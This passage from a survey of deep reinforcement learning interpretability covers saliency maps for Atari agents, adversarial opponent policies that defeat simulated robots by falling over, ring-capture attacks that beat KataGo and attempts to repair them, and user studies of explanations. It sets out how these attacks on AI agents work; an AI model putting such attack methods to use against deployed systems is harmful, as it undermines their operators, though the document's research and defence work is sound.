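Here $a^*$ is the action the agent chooses on the real frame $s$, and $a_{ij}$ is the action it chooses when pixel $(i,j)$ is black. If the action stays the same, the score is zero. For the two-pixel policy from the first section, pixel 1 scores 0.1, the difference between the Q-values of up (1.2) and down (1.1), and pixel 2 correctly scores zero. A variant of this map that compares action probabilities was almost uniform in all four games, so it showed little.

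The second kind of map starts from the smallest change to the whole frame that alters the agent's move, and splits that change into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are broad, smooth variations in brightness, and high frequencies are fine speckle. The map shows how coarse or fine the misleading pattern is, but not where it lies on the screen. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the changes that misled adversarially trained agents had more of their energy at low frequencies. Adversarial training therefore seems to make agents relatively more sensitive to smooth patterns.

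It also concentrated the sensitivity in fewer pixels. Squaring Korkmaz's measure of concentration gives the number of equally sensitive pixels, out of 7,056, that would produce the same score:

| Game | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |

In RoadRunner, the two agents were also sensitive to different areas. The ordinary agent was most sensitive to several rows of pixels in a part of the screen it can never visit, while the adversarially trained agent was most sensitive to a column elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two agents had similar patterns, and Korkmaz identified the sensitive area as the fuel gauge. In Freeway, the ordinary agent was sensitive in the area where it moves, while the adversarially trained agent's map showed a regular grid. Korkmaz suggested that adversarial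 training separates an agent's weak points from the features that matter for its task.

An agent can be right to be sensitive to an area it can't reach, as the fuel gauge in BankHeist shows. The getaway car can't drive onto the gauge, but the player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so a good agent should react to the gauge. The rows in RoadRunner may also contain something useful, or they may be irrelevant. Korkmaz did not report any games with those rows altered, which would have helped to settle the question.

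### Sensitivity over time

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined many frames into one map. For each frame $i$, the method computes a gradient $g_i$, the direction of change that most quickly makes the agent's preferred action less probable. It then finds the single pattern $G$ that best matches these directions across $n$ frames:

$$G = \arg\max_{\lVert z \rVert = 1} \ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (z \cdot g_i)^2$$

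Korkmaz noted that image compression reversed the signs of the Pong map but left it otherwise similar. The reversal has no meaning because, due to the square, $G$ and its negative fit equally well.

Korkmaz also measured how well the pattern from one set of games accounts for the sensitivity in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same policy played the ordinary game again, the score was 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong, so two Pong maps can differ considerably even if only the course of play has changed. Blurring the screen lowered the scores further, to 0.27 in Freeway and 0.08 in Pong.

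Adversarially trained agents again had sensitive areas, but these were smaller and in different places from those of the ordinary agents. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied more from frame to frame, with sudden spikes. Such an agent might withstand small changes through most of a game but still be easy to mislead at a few moments, which an average over the whole game would hide. Korkmaz plotted standardised values, so the curves probably show how uneven the sensitivity is, not which agent is more sensitive overall. They also don't show how many points an agent would lose during a spike.

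### Why these maps do not show what an agent uses

An agent's move can depend entirely on an object yet stay the same when that object changes slightly. The two-pixel policy chooses its move from pixel 1 alone, but the move changes only if that pixel darkens from 0.9 to below 0.18. A map of the effects of tiny changes would therefore be dark at pixel 1.

An agent can also be easy to mislead when no small object on the screen determines its move. Suppose the gap between an agent's two best Q-values is 0.1, and each of the 7,056 pixels shifts the gap by 0.01 times its brightness. Removing a ball of eight pixels changes the gap by at most 0.08, so the agent makes the same move without the ball. But changing every pixel by 1/255 in whichever direction narrows the gap shifts it by about 0.28, enough to reverse the decision.

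Blacking out a pixel usually changes its value by much more than 1/255, but it removes only a small part of most objects. An agent that follows a car made up of dozens of pixels may not react when one of them goes dark.

### Opponents that win by falling over

An attacker can rarely edit a network's inputs directly. For example, other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but they can't make a building disappear from the image. So Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, asked whether an opponent could mislead a trained policy just by the way it moves.

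Gleave and colleagues attacked released policies for contests between simulated robots. Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had trained these policies for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents. The policies receive the positions, velocities and contact forces of their own joints and the positions of the opponent's joints, but no images. Gleave and colleagues kept each original policy (the "victim") fixed and trained a new opponent to beat it, using less than 3% as many steps. The new opponent could play against the victim but had no access to its weights.

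In a contest called You Shall Not Pass, the victim is a runner trying to get past a blocker to a finish line. The blocker from the original release won 47% of games, and the new one won 86%. In the videos, the new blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the new goalkeeper also stays on the ground and usually wins.

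A sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the kneeling opponent won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best released opponent won.

The researchers found this weakness by changing the opponent in the victims' environment. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, argued that the weakness would be hard to find by hand because the new opponents don't look challenging to a person. The victims had also done well against a range of ordinary opponents.

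An opponent that lies on the ground is unlike anything in the victims' training, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse them. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. In the shootout, they won as many as 30% to 50%, so some of the new goalkeeper's success may be due to poor kicking.

### Hiding the opponent from the victim

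The videos leave open whether the blocker gets in the runner's way or misleads it. To separate the two, Gleave and colleagues gave the victim a fixed, typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. The victim's network and the opponent's behaviour stayed the same. In You Shall Not Pass, this reversed the result:

| Opponent | Wins when the victim sees its position | Wins when its position is hidden |
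|---|---|---|
| Released blocker | 47% | 78% |
| New blocker | 86% | At most 1% |

When the runner cannot observe its opponent, it does worse against the released blocker, as expected, but wins 99% of games against the new one. The new blocker's body is therefore not much of an obstacle. The test shows that the runner falls because of what it observes about the opponent, but it does not explain how the network turns that information into a fall.

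The pictures of the victims' activations only describe the failure. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations at each step and fitted a statistical model to those from games against a normal opponent. Activations from games against the new opponents were the least probable under this model. On a t-SNE map, they were also separate from those from normal games and more widely scattered. The researchers tried eight settings for the map and kept the one with the clearest picture.

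Unusual activations cannot be the whole explanation, because random opponents produced activations that were almost as improbable and still lost nearly every game of sumo and You Shall Not Pass. In sumo, even some released opponents produced activations as improbable as those from random play. The failure itself may also cause some of the difference, since a falling robot receives unusual readings from its own joints. Moving the activations back towards their normal range and checking whether the runner stayed upright would have tested whether unusual activations cause the fall.

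Gleave and colleagues also compared humanoid wrestlers with four-legged ones. The new opponents did much worse against the four-legged victims, which observe 15 numbers about the opponent's position instead of 24. The researchers took this to support the idea that more observations give an opponent more ways to mislead a victim. But four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

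### Retraining the victims

Adversarial training helped the runner against the blocker it trained with, cutting that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against this new blocker lost its ability to handle the released one. When Gleave and colleagues trained a runner against both blockers, it kept most of that ability, although the released blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

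The researchers then trained a new blocker against each retrained runner. The new blockers won at least as often as the first had, but they did it by lying where the runner would trip over them, a change that the win rates alone would not have shown. Gleave considered the change a sign of real progress, because the retrained runners seemed harder to confuse and the blockers had to use physical contact.

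### Rings of stones in Go

The simulated robots were far less skilled than people at running and wrestling, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked a much stronger player, the Go program KataGo, whose networks are public, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo combines a network trained by self-play with a search through possible future moves. Its strength depends largely on how many search steps, called visits, it makes per move.

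Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimated KataGo to be well above the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save. Even at ten million visits per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

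For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two boards that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The activations were similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. This is a promising lead, but the team did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo would then evaluate the ring correctly.

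KataGo's developers began training it against the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The improved networks soon beat the original adversary almost every time. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against one of these networks at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later KataGo network and two other possible repairs. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against all three and let the defenders use 65,536 visits per move:

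| Defender | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo network from May 2024, with training on ring positions | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three still lost to attacks on rings. The variations looked minor to people, who could defend against each about equally easily, but a network that had learned to handle one shape often misjudged the next. The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself may rarely see a ring exploited.

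The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the nine-round network in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Protecting a network against any one fixed attack also takes fairly little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might work.

Later results are encouraging but come from less demanding tests. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In games starting from positions that already contained a ring, it lost 24% to the original adversary, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. They did not train a new adversary against their network, a test that the earlier repairs failed.

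In July 2026, the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a two-stone handicap and apparently did not use the ring attack, so the match is weak evidence of whether the repairs work. KataGo has since gained its own transformer networks. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they play better and misread complicated fights less often, but it does not mention rings. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary.

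## What people learn from seeing the explanations

Nearly all the interpretations described so far came from researchers who specialise in neural networks. Several teams have tested whether other people can use the same pictures to understand an agent. Some studies measure whether people are satisfied with an explanation, while others measure whether they can predict what the agent will do or tell that it has a flaw. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

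Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents they had trained and released. One agent relied on the planted hint pixels, and the other, a control, relied on the game. The two agents played almost identically. The students watched videos of both and said which had the more robust strategy, then answered again after watching the same videos with saliency maps. With the maps, the number who picked the control agent rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%), and the number who picked the agent that relied on the hint pixels fell from 15 (48.4%) to 8 (25.8%).

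Everyone saw the maps second, so some students may have changed their answers only because they had watched the agents for longer. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much this mattered. The planted hints were also unusually easy to spot. With the maps, 21 students said that the flawed agent mainly used the hints, but at least three of them still did not choose the other agent as more robust.

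### Choosing which moments to show

Behaviour summaries reduce an agent's play to a few short clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose the clips by giving each state an importance score:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state's importance score is high when the agent's network predicts that the best action will earn much more reward than the worst. In the experiments, the software ran 50 games, kept the five most important states and showed each in a clip of 40 steps.

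Suppose a Pac-Man agent meets these three situations, each with three possible moves:

| Situation | Q-values | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 52, 51, 50 | 2 |
| Ghost next to the player | 60, 20, 5 | 55 |
| Two ghosts closing in from both sides | 48, 47, 45 | 3 |

In the last situation, only one move is safe, but the network has not learned to recognise the trap. A summary with room for one clip will show the agent escaping from the single ghost and leave out the trap that kills it. As with the searches for bad game states, the selection depends on the agent's own estimates, a limitation Amir and Amir acknowledge. *xSRL* (2024), a method for agents with safety limits, instead picks the states with the highest estimated risk, but this also works only if the risk estimate is right.

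A rare failure may also never occur in the games used to build the summary. If an agent fails in one game out of a thousand, 50 games have about a 5% chance of including a failure. Even a failure with a high importance score can be left out if several near-identical escapes score higher. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this problem by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping the more important of the two.

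Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for different lengths of time. The agents calculated Q-values from seven hand-designed features, not with a deep network. Forty people watched pairs of summaries with the scores hidden and chose which agent should play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on.

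In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further when the two agents were close in ability. People again chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out. So an auditor's confidence after watching a summary is a poor guide to whether the summary showed enough.

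### Adding saliency maps to the clips

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested summaries and saliency maps together. They trained three DQN agents to play Ms Pacman with different rewards. One received the ordinary score, one got points only for power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The team published its code and the videos.

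This version of the game has nine joystick actions, and the agents hardly ever used some of them, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. The researchers therefore changed the importance score to the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. But if "left" and "up-left" are equally good ways to escape a ghost, the new score is zero even though every other action is fatal.

They divided 133 people recruited online into four groups, which saw random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, chose the better agent in each pair and rated the explanations:

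| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for naming important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction when analysing strategies, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw random clips without maps did little better than chance at choosing the better agent. Adding maps brought no statistically significant improvement on any of these measures. Adding them to random clips halved the score for naming important objects, but the published test checked only for improvements, so it did not assess this drop.

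The maps may have helped people describe what an agent was doing. Written descriptions scored an average of 2.13 when HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips included maps and 1.50 when they didn't, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.088). The difference came mainly from people noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

Fewer than a third of participants' justifications in the strategy task mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its highlights were spread widely, but the researchers took this as a sign that it had not yet learned what was important. The maps were also part of the problem. When Huber and colleagues randomised the network's weights, they found that the maps hardly reflected the last layers, where the network distinguishes between actions, so even a careful viewer could not have learned from them why an agent went left rather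 than right.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

Reward decomposition shows what kinds of reward an agent expects from each action. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward $c$, and these add up to the usual one:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

If attacking a fort has a Q-value of 90, the display might show a bar of +120 for damage to enemies and one of −30 for damage to friends. Attacking a tank might have bars of +70 and −5, for a Q-value of 65. The bars show that the agent prefers the fort despite the greater expected harm to its own side.

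Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared these bars with saliency maps. They built a simple strategy game, trained an agent to play it and published the game and study materials. Their 124 participants had never taken an AI course. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw maps, bars or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quarter of the screen the agent would attack, then saw its move and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

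People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, the bars clearly helped (p = 0.012), while the benefit of the maps was uncertain (p = 0.086). *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) later combined HIGHLIGHTS summaries with reward bars instead of saliency maps. Both helped, and the bars were more useful for identifying an agent's priorities.

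Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. In the strategy game, no group predicted best overall, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. On two decisions, all four groups did no better than random guessing, because the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. On three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. People with neither could apply a simple rule, such as expecting an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while some of the others tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

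This test was demanding because participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one. Iyer and colleagues also found that maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting a Pac-Man agent's moves. Prediction tests can also be too easy. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the explanation must not include the agent's next action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move first without written explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of any improvement, as in the student survey.

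An explanation can help someone with a task without helping them understand the agent. Puri and colleagues used chess puzzles to test their saliency maps on people. A map that highlights the right pieces can be a good hint even if the person learns nothing about where the chess program goes wrong.

### Finding a flaw

Eight participants in the strategy-game study, all non-experts, discovered a flaw that nobody had planted. The agent predicted large penalties for harming friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training, when the agent sometimes attacked friendly units at random to explore. It learned to predict penalties from these attacks and continued to do so after they stopped. All eight participants had seen the reward bars, which displayed the predicted penalties directly, but most people who saw the bars did not mention the flaw.

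Olson and colleagues tested the detection of a planted flaw. They trained two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which could not see its own ship. Sixty people who were not machine-learning experts watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning and what it could not see. They then looked at 20 pairs of game images, ten for each agent, and answered again. Half saw counterfactual states. The other half saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently:

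| Measure | Counterfactual states | Similar real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent before seeing the images | 57% | 63% |
| Chose the flawed agent afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Identified the exact flaw afterwards | 60% | 17% |

Before seeing the images, nobody in either group had identified the exact flaw. Both groups had a second chance to answer, so a second look alone cannot explain why the group shown counterfactual states improved. The decline in the group shown real frames could be due to chance, but those frames did not help much. They often differed from the original in so many ways that people could not tell which difference mattered.

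The task was still easier than an ordinary audit. Participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty and chose the flaw from a list of four objects. To find it, they only had to notice which object stayed still in that agent's counterfactual states. Olson and colleagues also chose an image generator setting for the flawed agent that made the changes easier to see, which may have exaggerated the contrast between the agents.

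The result also shows that an image can be useful without being faithful. People identified the flaw from a pattern across many images, even though the later test by Huber, Demmler and colleagues suggests that most of the images probably did not lead the agent to take the intended action.

Participants' satisfaction with the explanations was a poor guide to how well they performed. All 60 said they found the explanations useful, including the group whose accuracy fell from 63% to 47%. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not. It could reveal such a mismatch because it measured how well people recognised the causes of an agent's failures separately from their satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

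*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for a flaw themselves. They describe the start, the end and some events of a clip, and the software finds matching recordings. Someone who notices that a Frogger agent sometimes hops backwards for no obvious reason can ask for more clips of this, then for clips where the road ahead was clear. The search does not depend on the agent's Q-values, so it can find a failure that HIGHLIGHTS would rate as unimportant. But it can return only situations already in the recordings, and users have to describe them in terms that an expert chose in advance.

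In a debugging task, 13 graduate students looked for what triggered an agent's faulty behaviour, eight with the search system and five with a HIGHLIGHTS summary. The search group did better, and Amitai and colleagues observed them testing and rejecting their own hypotheses. With groups this small, one or two unusually good students could account for much of the difference.

### Maps that give away the answer

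One reason for the weak results with saliency maps could be that the maps were unfaithful or hard to read. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested this on image classifiers, with participants who had machine-learning experience. In one task, participants decided which of two models was better at detecting trains and buses. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Some saw maps from two common methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. Others saw artificial "oracle" maps, which used simple highlighting patterns to indicate the correct answer. The maps appeared either only with the practice examples or with the test questions too:

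| Maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM, practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After Im and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no other group differed significantly from the group without maps. The published percentages are consistent with groups of about six people, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit. The oracle result is still surprising, because those maps nearly gave away the answer. Participants interpreted them in widely different ways, even though the maps followed simple rules.

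As in the strategy game, the maps sometimes improved people's descriptions without improving their decisions. One of the two models mistook cars for buses and trains, and 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned this, compared with 16.7% of those without maps. In the blurring task, ordinary maps seemed to distract people from a simpler pattern. When the model had found no train or bus in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Among people without maps, 83.3% noticed this, but only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps did.
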